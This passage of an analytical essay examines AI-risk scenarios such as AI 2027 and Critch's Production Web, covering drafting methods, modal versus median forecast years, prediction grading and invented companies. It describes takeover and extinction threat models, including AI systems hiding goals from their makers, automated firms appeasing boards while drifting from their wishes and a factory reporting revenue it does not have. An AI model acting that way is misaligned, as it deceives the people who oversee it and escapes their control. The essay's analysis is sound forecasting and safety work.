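Lifland wrote most of a first version in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, and Larsen joined them around the middle of that year. The team kept the year-by-year approach but used shorter periods. It wrote the story up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. Then it discarded the draft and started again. The tabletop exercises and outside reviewers, who included dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technical side, gave the team other people's ideas of what governments and companies would do next.

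The team says it had no particular ending in mind and reached the catastrophe first. To write the more hopeful ending, it went back to the committee's decision and asked what would most likely leave people in control from there. In Kokotajlo's terms, this is writing backwards, because the team knew the outcome before it knew the events.

Lifland told AXRP that the team spent some time on a safer version, in which people had more than a two- or three-month pause to solve alignment. They had trouble writing one that seemed realistic, mainly because of what it required of relations between countries. Their difficulty suggests that a long pause is hard to arrange, although it may also reflect their assumptions about how China and the United States would behave.

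The forecasts published with the scenario influenced the story to different degrees. The team forecast computing power early and copied the results into the story. It also listed hypotheses about the AIs' goals and used the one it thought most likely. Most of the work on when powerful AI would arrive came later, when changing the story's dates would have required a lot of rewriting. This work affected the spacing between some milestones, but Lifland said the timing forecasts mainly served to explain the team's reasoning.

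### The most likely year and the median year

The team chose 2027 because it was their modal year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do all the cognitive work people can. A modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the one in which the chance that the event has already happened reaches 50%. The median can be much later than the mode if a lot of the probability is spread over the distant future, as in these invented numbers:

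| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% |
| 2027 | 16% | 21% |
| 2028 | 14% | 35% |
| 2029 | 11% | 46% |
| 2030 | 8% | 54% |
| Later or never | 46% | — |

Here the most likely single year is 2027 and the median is 2030. Someone with these beliefs could name 2027 as their best guess and still bet against it at five to one.

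AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median year for AGI as 2028 and Lifland's as 2031, as of April 2025, when the team published the scenario. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began drafting, and moved to 2028 about two months before publication. Alexander, announcing the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, admitted that the team had kept 2027 partly because it was still Kokotajlo's modal year and partly because changing it would be annoying.

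In a story told year by year, each period depends on the one before. These connections let readers check the dates, but they also make the dates hard to correct. An author who delays one milestone by a year has to work out what governments and rival companies do with the extra time.

Lifland said the title made people focus on the year more than the team had expected, and that some were annoyed to learn 2027 wasn't the authors' median. On 22 November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been its modal year and that its medians were somewhat later. The confusion continued when newspapers covered the team's new forecasting model. Some articles implied that the authors had been confident of 2027, and some compared the old modal year with a new median. Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2028 to December 2030 by January 2026, but measuring from 2027 makes the change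 look about a year bigger. AI Futures Project objected to the comparison but conceded that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

Using median dates throughout would not have solved the problem, because the time between two median dates can differ from the median time between the events. Suppose a project has two independent stages, and each has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median length of each stage is one year, but the chance that both are quick is 36%, so the median time to finish the project is eleven years. A timeline that used the median finishing date for each stage would show the second stage taking ten years, although its median length is one year.

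Lifland's forecasts have the same feature. His median dates for fully automated coding and for AI that beats top experts at nearly everything were three years apart, but his median estimate of the time between them was about 15 months. A story that used his median dates would have a takeoff more than twice as long as that estimate.

### Wars, scandals and laws

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025) that the timeline is too smooth. It leaves out the wars, scandals and laws that could interrupt AI development, and so is an example of the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take by assuming it will go to plan.

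Real projects suffer from events that have nothing to do with them, but an author who follows one chain of causes from year to year will tend to leave those out. *AI 2027* includes the theft of Agent-2, a leak to the *New York Times* and a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but these all grow out of the race to build AI.

Lifland largely accepted the criticism when AXRP asked how realistic the scenario was meant to be. If an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, he said, an author who always writes the most likely outcome for each month will never include one. Yet over the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, the chance of at least one such event is about 60%. With five unrelated kinds of event, each at 3% a month, the author should expect four or five events in total.

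A story made up entirely of likely steps can be a poor picture of what usually happens. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most likely single sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, but 100 tosses will produce about 40 tails on average.

The missing events probably make *AI 2027* too fast on balance, though this is less clear. A complicated project can usually go wrong in more ways than it can go unexpectedly well, but some surprises would speed AI up. A war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, while a security scare could persuade a government to spend heavily on AI, much as the theft of Agent-2 intensifies the race in the scenario. Lifland made some allowance for missing factors in his own forecast. The two versions of the team's model gave 2027 and 2028 as median dates for a superhuman coder, and he chose 2030, in part because the model might be leaving out something important.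 The story puts the superhuman coder in March 2027, with no such allowance.

He thought the team perhaps should have "sampled more crazy things happening". Sampling here means picking events at random according to how likely they are, so that a few improbable ones get in. He also saw why authors avoid it, since critics can single out any strange event and correctly say that it will probably never happen. Asked Yudkowsky's question about how they know a detail, authors would have to admit that they picked the earthquake or the assassination more or less at random. The story would be more realistic overall, but it would contain more details that nobody had a specific reason to believe.

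## How the dated stories compared with events

By December 2026, nearly every date in Kokotajlo's 2021 story had passed, along with the first year and a half of *AI 2027*. Several people, including Kokotajlo, have compared both stories with what happened. Critch's Production Web has no dates, so nobody could check it in the same way.

### The 2021 story from 2022 to 2024

The LessWrong post *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) scores the first three years of Kokotajlo's story. It lists everything in those chapters that could reasonably count as a meaningful prediction, 35 in all. Some were precise, such as a claim that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters. Others were vague, such as "The hype is building," which the post counts as a prediction for 2022.

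Each prediction received two scores. Correctness ran from 0 (clearly wrong) through 1 (ambiguous or a near miss) to 2 (clearly right). Difficulty ran from 1, for something already generally known, to 5, for a prescient claim with no trend behind it. The scales came from a report by a group called Arb that judged the records of well-known futurists.

| Chapter | Predictions | Wrong | Partly correct or ambiguous | Fully correct |
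|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2024 | 16 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| All | 35 | 7 | 9 | 19 |

The bottom row of this table is the sum of the yearly rows. The post's own bottom row has 8 partly correct and 6 wrong predictions, which brings its overall total to only 33. A commenter noticed the error but gave the corrected total as 37, which is also wrong. The grader had found 33 predictions by hand and an AI model had found two more, so the published totals may be older than the rows. The published average for correctness is also different, at 1.43 out of 2 instead of the 1.34 calculated from the rows.

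On any of these figures, a little over half the predictions were fully correct. The share fell from 78% for 2022 to 50% for 2023 and 44% for 2024. One would expect a decline when each year builds on the one before, but this one is gentle. If the story is judged as a single claim that every prediction would come true, it had already failed in 2022, when one prediction turned out wrong. Most of the other predictions didn't depend on that one, so they could still come true.

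The scores are rough because the grader spent about an hour on all 35 predictions and relied mostly on intuition, with an occasional quick search. Several scores changed after Lifland saw a draft, though he didn't check every prediction carefully.

Two of the predictions that most impressed the grader show how much the grades depend on such judgements. Kokotajlo had written that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The grader first supported this with a model trained on 3.5 × 10²⁴, about fourteen times fewer. A commenter suggested Grok-2, which fits much better at 3 × 10²⁵, and the grader switched to it. Kokotajlo had also written that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview with Kokotajlo for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2026) listed this claim among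 those that didn't come true, because companies did train some bigger models, and Kokotajlo agreed. The claim can be judged right or wrong depending on what counts as "substantially" bigger.

Even listing the claims takes judgement. The grader also asked o3-mini, an OpenAI model, to list them, and it extracted 29 predictions, 23 of them valid. It found one that the grader had missed, in a sentence containing the words "I predict". Without access to web search, o3-mini also scored the predictions for 2022 and 2023. Its correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale spanning two points.

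For comparison, the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness in Arb's report. As the grader acknowledged, the comparison is hardly fair, since Asimov made his predictions an average of 36 years ahead and Kokotajlo made his at most about three years ahead.

From skimming the list, the grader also got the impression that specific technical claims had done better than claims about society. The post doesn't score the two groups separately, but Kokotajlo's own account of his hits and misses suggests the same pattern.

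### Right destinations and wrong routes

Kokotajlo was most clearly right about how developers would use language models. He imagined "bureaucracies" in which one AI calls on others and another reviews their work, much like today's agent frameworks or scaffolding. He also imagined models writing "notes to self" while working out an answer, which resembles what is now called chain of thought. He predicted that in 2023 AI revenue would be high enough to repay training costs within about a year. Collier noted that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $2 billion by the end of that year. Kokotajlo expected useful AI assistants to arrive in 2026 and still thinks that was right.

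He told her that he worked out these steps by asking what the obvious next use of the technology would be, and that he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. If so, he deserves more credit for the order of events than for the dates.

Kokotajlo's largest error was his forecast about propaganda. In the story, AI-driven persuasion and censorship grow until political groups retreat into separate internets, and by 2026 liberals and conservatives use different technology. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter, and many people on the left stayed on it. Kokotajlo thought his mistake might have been assuming that technology companies would keep moderating in a left-leaning direction and so drive their opponents to build alternatives. He didn't entirely give up the prediction, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results and the effect of AI propaganda could be larger than it looks.

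Kokotajlo also expected new chip factories to ease the chip shortage in 2024, writing "Lots of new fabs" without giving a number. The LessWrong grader counted seven new factories from 2022 to 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Kokotajlo accepted that he had been too optimistic but said his predictions weren't quantitative enough to establish by how much.

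The story's route to AI assistants was wrong as well. In the 2025 chapter, developers combine language models with game-playing AI and train them on Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, and this work leads to the assistants of 2026. In reality, an AI called Cicero played Diplomacy well in 2022, but the agents of 2025 came from training on mathematics, coding and web research. A grader who checked only whether assistants arrived in 2026 would give the story full marks and miss that a central link in its causal chain was wrong. This matters because a failure story's argument usually lies in how one event leads to the next.

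Nobody appears to have given the chapters for 2025 and 2026 a numerical score, but evidence from 2026 bears on several of their claims:

- **Bigger models would stop being the exciting part, and developers would let models work for longer instead (2025).** This was largely right. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had run a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that pretraining had kept driving progress alongside longer reasoning and agent scaffolding.
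- **Safety researchers would contrive situations in which an AI could seem to profit from treachery, then argue over the results (2025).** Collier thought this had happened a lot in 2025.
- **AI assistants would do serious economic work (2026).** This was right, and perhaps too cautious. The newsletter Second Thoughts put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at around $60 billion in 2026.
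- **Assistants would play video games with their users (2026).** This was mostly wrong. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red*, a game that many children finish, for the first time in May, and took about 112,000 steps. Kokotajlo said he should have done some rough sums on the business case, since processing video is expensive and the feature would bring in little money.
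- **Hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots (2026).** This was too low. Kokotajlo put the real figure in the billions.

A score also doesn't measure whether a passage raised a good question. In the story's account of how chatbots come to describe themselves, companies first train them to deny having feelings, and users then grow dissatisfied with the answer. Kokotajlo considered the details partly right and partly wrong, but he valued the passage because he hadn't thought to ask about the subject until he reached it in the story.

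### The first grades for *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* team put numbers in its scenario partly so it could later compare them with events. In February 2026 it graded its predictions for 2025, using data through the end of that year, and concluded that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace.

The team estimated a multiplier for each of 15 quantitative predictions. A multiplier of 1 means that events moved as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the leading company in the scenario is worth $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and reached $500 billion in October. The increase took more than twice as long as predicted, and Lifland later gave the multiplier as 44%.

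| Measure | *AI 2027* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The team then grouped the predictions into categories and averaged across the categories, which gave results between 58% and 66%. Averaging the individual predictions would have given the team's own predictions a higher grade, with a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. The team reasonably rejected this method because 7 of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considered less informative than what AI systems could do.

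The results depended just as much on other choices, such as which projection was used for comparison. Progress in the length of coding tasks that an AI can complete 80% of the time was 1.04 times as fast as one of the team's projections and 0.66 times as fast as another. The team later found an error in the second projection, which it had published on a graph.

The lowest mark, 17%, went to the measure closest to the plot, how much AI speeds up research on AI software. In replies on Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo explained that AI's usefulness had grown at about the rate the team expected, but from a lower starting point. A trial by METR, an independent evaluator, published after the scenario, had found that early-2025 tools slowed experienced programmers down. Overestimating the starting point lowers the grade. For example, a forecaster might think AI now makes research 20% faster and expect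 40% in a year. If the true figures turn out to be 5% and 24%, the speed-up has grown by 19 points, close to the 20 predicted, but by only 4 when measured from the forecaster's mistaken starting point.

Most of the qualitative predictions were accurate. AI agents appeared, impressed people and often failed at ordinary tasks, and coding agents became useful before personal assistants did. The team admitted that some of the predictions were easy. Its description of how companies train a model to follow a written specification was already true when it was published.

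Outsiders reached different conclusions from much the same evidence. *Checking in on AI-2027*, a LessWrong post from October 2025, concluded that the predictions for August had come true about a month late. It gave Claude Opus 4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified as 80%, whereas AI Futures Project recorded 74.5%. A commenter, Aaron Staley, objected that the post used scores from models that made many attempts in parallel, and that it had replaced another test, OSWorld, with its revised version. The author defended both choices. Another commenter thought the post gave too much credit for forecasts that were made only four months ahead and had surprised hardly anyone at the time.

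### Revisions in August and November 2026

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% of the predicted pace, and used 75% as a working figure. Company revenue had by then passed the scenario's projection. But the team had also stopped grading the predictions about mid-2025 test scores, which included the poor result on SWE-bench, and those about computing power in late 2025. The rise from 65% to 75% therefore reflects both real events and the change in which predictions were graded.

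The team judged the scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to be very accurate. The next section, "China Wakes Up", was less accurate, since there was no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects. The largest numerical error concerned how much the public cares about AI. The team's chosen survey showed no increase, although the team felt that AI had become a much bigger topic. A commenter replied that the survey was more trustworthy than the team's impression. Someone else suggested leaving the measure out because public attention doesn't affect the pace of AI progress. Leaving it out would have raised the score again.

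Three months later, the measure that had scored lowest in February moved ahead of the story. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the forecasting model they had used in August, this had less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive of the three authors'.

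On this measure, the story did better than the model its authors built afterwards, even though they had spent a year explaining that the story was faster than their median forecast. This result is uncertain because METR would not have been surprised by any overall figure from 1.3 to 3, and at the low end of that range the story might no longer do better. The estimate also covers only one company.

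### What a good score is evidence for

Dates and numbers made the stories checkable, while vaguer claims left the grader to decide what Kokotajlo meant. The grades do not test the alignment failure itself. Kokotajlo ended his 2021 story in 2026 because, as he wrote when posting *AI 2027*, he had "chickened out" of continuing to AGI. In the newer scenario, Agent-4 turns against its makers in the second half of 2027. The most relevant prediction in the February grading was that AI models would cause no public incident as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024 without encouragement from users. In July 2025 the chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler", and the team couldn't decide whether this counted, because users had prompted some of the behaviour. Either way, public misbehaviour by a chatbot is very different from an AI hiding its goals from the company that built it.

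One reader at Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, an ordinary one up to early 2027 and a discontinuous one afterwards, and argued that the first doesn't imply the second. The force of this objection depends on whether people who reject the second story would have expected the first one anyway. Suppose a reader gives the second story a 10% chance of being roughly right. The reader also thinks that accurate early chapters are 60% likely if the second story is right and 50% likely if it is wrong. Once the early chapters prove accurate, the chance becomes

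(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.12

or about 12%. An impressive record has moved the reader by two percentage points.

Evidence is more useful when it helps decide between the two camps. The newsletter originally said that their predictions do not diverge until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland replied that there would be useful evidence earlier for anyone who looked carefully, and the writer softened the claim. The acceleration METR reported in November is evidence of this kind, because the second half of *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up its own development. It supports the story's account of how fast AI develops, but not its account of the AIs' goals.

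Kokotajlo gave a similar answer when Collier asked how much his record should increase her trust in *AI 2027*. He said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and pointed out that the new scenario covers a shorter period but many more changes in technology.

### One well-known success

*What 2026 looks like* became Kokotajlo's most popular post, and people still discuss it in large part because it was accurate. When Alexander announced *AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, he wrote, "He got it all right", then listed exceptions, including the propaganda and the dates for chip export controls and Diplomacy. People probably would not have praised a badly wrong story or graded its predictions.

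Luck alone can produce a famous success if enough people try. Suppose 20 people had each written a dated story in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of matching events impressively by accident. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

or 64%, and that story is the one people would remember. A fairer test would choose the stories before anyone knew how they had turned out. The vignettes that AI Impacts collected in 2021 would be a natural place to start, although many of their authors were practising rather than forecasting.

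Other dated forecasts, not written as stories, have done less well. *2025 in AI predictions*, a collection with verdicts, includes a forecast that AI would score 75% on a difficult test called Humanity's Last Exam by the end of 2025. The best result by then was 37.2%. The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. A 2026 scorecard of the same name rated three of the essay's major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade.

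Selection bias is less of a problem for *AI 2027*, because readers already had reason to follow Kokotajlo's forecasts when his team published it in April 2025. A respectable score on this second attempt is therefore better evidence of his skill than the first success was. But it is evidence about only one forecaster and his colleagues, and it doesn't establish that writing a story helped them forecast.

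A survey by AI Digest comes close to providing a comparison for the dated stories, because its respondents forecast some of the same things without writing a story. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes the survey's questions as split about evenly between test scores related to AI research and effects on the real world. Respondents predicted a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was 81%. *AI 2027* was also too optimistic about this test. Respondents expected the leading AI companies to earn about half of their actual revenue, whereas *AI 2027*'s revenue figure for the leading company was only slightly low.

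Todd compared a wider range of forecasters over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it, by a small margin. In a period like that, anyone who expected very fast progress would have beaten most other forecasters, whether or not they wrote a story.

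## Unnamed and invented companies

To grade *AI 2027*, its team had to compare the invented company OpenBrain with real companies. The $500 billion valuation was OpenAI's, but the coding score came from a model made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. An author who invents a company can combine the best features of several real ones. The author also avoids accusing a real company, but readers can find it harder to tell what is being claimed about real companies.

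### No name, an invented name or a real one

Critch's Production Web begins with "various competing tech companies" that develop similar software. He doesn't give their names, number or countries. Omitting these details widens the claim, just as writing "one day" instead of a date does, because the story could be about any companies that build the software.

Other stories use an invented company as a stand-in for a real one. *AI 2027* has OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. Gwern's MoogleBook sounds like a merger of Google and Facebook, and the company in Clymer's story is called OpenEye. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher, used a company called Magma in a 2022 essay about how ordinary training methods could lead to an AI takeover. She says little about Magma except how it trains its model and how hard it competes, so it could be almost any AI company. OpenBrain, by contrast,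 has a revenue figure, an office in San Francisco and a net approval rating of -35%.

Kokotajlo opened his 2021 story by crediting OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind with huge models trained on images as well as text. Because he used real names, readers can check the claim for each company. If he had written "the leading companies", he could have chosen afterwards which ones he meant. But real names go out of date. Facebook's parent company renamed itself Meta less than three months after he posted the story, and in 2023 Google merged DeepMind with another of its research groups.

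### The Production Web

Critch posted his story on 31 March 2021. It begins when researchers publish an algorithm that combines language skills with planning. Tech companies turn it into "management assistants", which analyze a firm's cash flow, workflows and internal messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can supervise their staff directly and settle conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers at many levels, including some chief executives, while firms that don't adopt it fall behind.

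The most automated firms negotiate and deliver fastest, so they do more and more of their business with each other. Firms in materials, property, construction and utilities team up with a new kind of manufacturer, whose robots can build almost anything. Eventually this group, called the production web, needs nothing from outside companies. One member develops software that can do engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the firms have no human workers.

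Each firm behaves roughly as if it wanted to maximise production in its industry. Its real objectives are encoded in a large network of numbers that was trained during the early boom and that nobody can interpret. Customers get plenty of cheap goods. The firms find banks too slow and switch to digital currencies, which leaves government auditors without a paper trail. Even the firms' board members can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. The courts are little help, because competition law is based on harm to consumers and consumers are doing well.

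People eventually agree that the companies' objectives are incompatible with human survival. By then the companies' facilities are everywhere, well defended, and necessary for people's basic needs. The companies no longer have to please anyone. They gradually use up or destroy things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans die out.

The table compares this version with Critch's two rewrites:

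| | Management first | Engineering first | Banks adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| First software | Recommends business decisions | Writes code from engineers' instructions | Recommends business decisions |
| First jobs to go | Managers, up to some chief executives | Engineers, up to some chief technology officers | Managers |
| Banks | Firms abandon them | Firms abandon them | Some automate and keep the business |
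| Governments | Lose track of the firms | Lose track of the firms | Demand detailed reports, then relax the rules to compete for the firms |
| Ending | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |

The version in which the banks adapt changes the most. Regulators respond sensibly to the loss of information by asking the firms to report what they spend and how it benefits society. But some countries offer looser rules, attract the firms and grow rich, and stricter countries have to follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find they can't do it without a civil war against the firms and everyone who depends on them.

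A fourth version takes about two years and does have an invented company. On the first day, CoinMart launches a digital currency called GasCoin and releases free software that can negotiate deals by email and take a cut of the profits. Developers use it to create organisations that run without people. By day 150 these have deals with almost every major company, and in the second year three of them start covering the Earth with factories that build more factories. CoinMart plays no part after the first day. Critch needed somebody to release the software, and any company that wanted people to use its currency could have filled that role.

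### Whether it matters who takes each step

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch compares the Production Web to a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others carry on and that person catches up, which makes the process robust. Different people may lead at different times without changing where the group ends up, which makes it agent-agnostic.

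In the Production Web, competition keeps the process going. Critch describes it as a control loop, a mechanism that corrects deviations the way a thermostat corrects a room's temperature. Producers slowed down by their managers or engineers lose business to faster ones. As long as this pressure continues, someone will eventually automate each job.

Critch thought that aligning or shutting down one company would not be enough, because others would take over its role. He wanted researchers and governments to reduce competitive pressure as well as make individual AI systems safe. If he is right, naming a company would mislead readers, who might conclude that the world would be safe if that company had better managers or a better safety team.

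The rewrites illustrate this claim but can't prove it, because Critch wrote all of them himself and decided which steps to change. The substitution test is more convincing when a critic picks the substitute.

The rewrites also test whether the process is agent-agnostic much more than whether it is robust. They change who automates first, but testing robustness requires someone in the story to try to stop the process. A serious attempt occurs only when the banks adapt, and Critch has it fail in one sentence about civil war.

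All the versions of the Production Web also assume that a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. A LessWrong reviewer, who admired the post enough to make everyone they mentored study it, objected to this assumption. Real companies can stay inefficient for years if they are big enough, and customers may not want to deal with machines. The reviewer expected that more work on the stories could fix most of these problems. Still, the most informative rewrite would have had some large firms keep their managers and survive.

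The same post contains two shorter stories in which it clearly could matter whether a person or a machine makes the decision. Two countries, called only A and B, build systems to detect attacks, and each threatens to annihilate the other if attacked. In one version, the systems retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In the other, human teams have orders to retaliate, and a malfunction misleads one of them, with the same result. But people don't always believe a warning. In 1983, when a warning system reported incoming American missiles, the Soviet officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it to be a false alarm. Critch's point about the danger of mutual threats still holds, but a person and a machine in the same position may not be equally likely to start a war.

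### Christiano's objection

Christiano thought the Production Web left out the most important step. In the comments, he asked why the firms stop benefiting their shareholders. If a firm's AI systems were aligned with its owners' goals, the firm would still automate, trade with other automated firms and produce as efficiently as it could, so it would compete just as well. It would differ only in what it did with the proceeds. He concluded that competition alone couldn't explain the ending and that the systems in the story must be badly misaligned.

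He also estimated how much an investor would lose by spending more on human needs. If the average investor saves 99% of their income and this one saves 95%, he reckoned that the investor's share of the world's wealth would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. In a simple model where wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the loss is even smaller. The investor's share, compared with what it was at the start, would be

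10,000^(0.95/0.99) / 10,000 ≈ 0.69

or about a third less. The investor would also be nearly 7,000 times richer than before. Competition of this kind would take a very long time to drive out people who spend a little on staying alive.

Critch replied by describing what might happen inside one company. At first, the board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that it is doing what they want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to act without consulting them, even though the AI may warn that its decisions will then match their wishes less closely. Other boards do the same, and each wishes the others would stop. The AI follows its instructions throughout. Critch blamed the outcome on the boards' failure to reach an agreement, which he thought better alignment techniques alone wouldn't fix.

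Christiano answered that an AI that satisfies its owners day to day while drifting from what they really want is a typical case of misalignment. Critch was willing to call the web as a whole misaligned, but maintained that each part could be aligned well enough for its owners to keep it running. They didn't resolve the disagreement.

The exchange reveals a weakness in how Critch told the story. He had asked another critic to point to a particular decision in which an AI system betrayed its owner. Christiano observed that the story describes few concrete decisions, so it was hard to tell whether any of them were misaligned. Critch's reply described one, and readers can ask whether a real board would give up those meetings or whether its insurers would allow it. The original story lacked a firm that had to choose between two courses of action. The missing name was not the problem, since the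 company in the reply is also unnamed.

Governments are just as anonymous in the story, and another commenter objected by naming real ones. The United States, its allies and China control much of the world economy and an even larger share of the AI industry. The commenter argued that a few governments could force everyone to slow down if their AI advisers were honest enough to warn them of approaching extinction. Critch's unnamed countries can always undercut one another because there is always another country, but once the countries are named, the question is whether the United States and China could reach an agreement and enforce it.

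### Is OpenBrain really OpenAI?

*AI 2027* uses a fictional company, OpenBrain, "to avoid singling out any one existing company". In the same brackets, it places the other companies 3 to 9 months behind OpenBrain. A reader could easily take both the invented name and this substantial forecast for scene-setting.

OpenBrain is a thinly disguised OpenAI. A chart of training runs shows OpenBrain's Agent-1 alongside OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenBrain's safety plan follows one that Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published in 2023, when both worked at OpenAI. Both companies' names also begin with "Open".

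The blogger SE Gyges (2025), in *agi probably not 2027*, described OpenBrain as a lightly fictionalised OpenAI and objected to how little its American rivals matter. In the story, these rivals are unnamed, and in July 2027 they release models nearly as capable as the ones OpenBrain had in January. They ask for rules to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has the president's support. In August the White House draws up a plan to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain if China threatens America's lead, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power from 20% to 50%.

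Gyges also thought that the story's assumptions were the ones OpenAI would want investors to believe, since a company that will soon leave its competitors behind is a much better investment than one of several with similar products. Gyges didn't claim that the story promoted OpenAI on purpose, but suspected that Kokotajlo had absorbed the company's view of the industry while working there. A commenter who knew Kokotajlo before he joined OpenAI replied that he had already held broadly similar views.

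A LessWrong user who annotated the critique argued that the story would make sense as written with another company in OpenBrain's role. The same would apply in China, where the story's government would merge the leading company's researchers with those of its competitors whether the leader was DeepSeek, which DeepCent resembles, or a rival such as Moonshot. Gyges found DeepCent easier to replace because the story describes it in much less detail. But Gyges thought Google would be much more likely to use a greatly improved model internally and much less likely to sell it directly to the public.

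OpenBrain already keeps Agent-2 and the full Agent-3 for its own research, and the public gets only a cheaper version, Agent-3-mini, in July 2027. That release matters to the plot because it convinces Silicon Valley that superintelligence is near, and hiring of new programmers almost stops. OpenBrain releases the model in response to its rivals' products. Google earns most of its money from advertising, so in OpenBrain's place it might feel less need to respond. If it released nothing, the public would know far less about AI when the whistleblower goes to the *New York Times* in October.

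Other details would need only small changes. In the story, Chinese spies copy Agent-2 from Nvidia servers by exploiting a weakness in how the servers protect their encryption keys. Google designs many of its own AI chips, so the spies would need another technique, but they could still steal the model.

One reader who discussed Gyges's essay thought that treating OpenBrain as OpenAI was a misreading, though an easy one for a casual reader to make. This reader was struck by the assumption that one American company gets so far ahead that its domestic rivals matter less than China does. One of the scenario's authors disagreed with most of Gyges's criticisms but praised Gyges for reading the whole scenario carefully.

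### When the choice of company matters

The size of the lead is a causal detail, and the team's own grading found that the real lead in late 2025 was much shorter. In the story, one committee decides whether OpenBrain slows down, and no other American company is close enough to make the decision pointless. Suppose that five companies were level instead, and that each had an 80% chance of slowing down after a serious warning, whatever the others did. The chance that all five would slow down is

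0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33

or about one in three. The government could improve those odds by ordering all of them to stop, but then the story would be about passing and enforcing a law. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the president effectively shuts down the five trailing companies' projects and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain, which leaves one American company to deal with.

A company's governance can matter as much as its lead. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes, a safety team that wanted to halt a project might need to convince only him. At a company with no dominant shareholder, it might need to persuade a board or a group of large investors. An author who writes "the company decided to continue" leaves out who decided and who could have overruled them. This omission is easy to miss when the company is invented, because readers can't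 look up how it is run.

Some arguments apply to any company. Corvane could be any firm that rewards a system for a number the system can falsify. Naming a real firm would add nothing to the argument and might start a quarrel about that firm's safety record. Critch's claim about competition doesn't need a real name either, provided that competition affects all the firms in the same way. Christiano objected that it might not, since firms with aligned systems could compete and still look after their owners.

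An author whose story depends on a particular kind of company can keep the invented name and describe the company's position openly. *AI 2027* gives OpenBrain's lead as 3 to 9 months, though only in brackets, so readers can dispute it. The story treats the trailing companies as a group, which gives readers much less to go on when they ask what those companies would do. The team's 2026 follow-up names two of OpenBrain's rivals, so readers can at least ask what each would do differently.

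## Everyday business detail

These stories include a lot of ordinary business and consumer activity. A factory in Christiano's 2021 story produces a great fourth-quarter report with no revenue behind it. In Critch's Production Web, workers replaced by machines leave with "very generous retirement packages", and the courts apply the consumer welfare standard, a doctrine of American competition law. An AI assistant in Kokotajlo's 2021 story orders toothpaste. Advertisements in *AI 2027* invite people to have an AI assistant order a burrito through the delivery app DoorDash, or open a budget spreadsheet and add up the month's expenses.

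### What the business detail replaced

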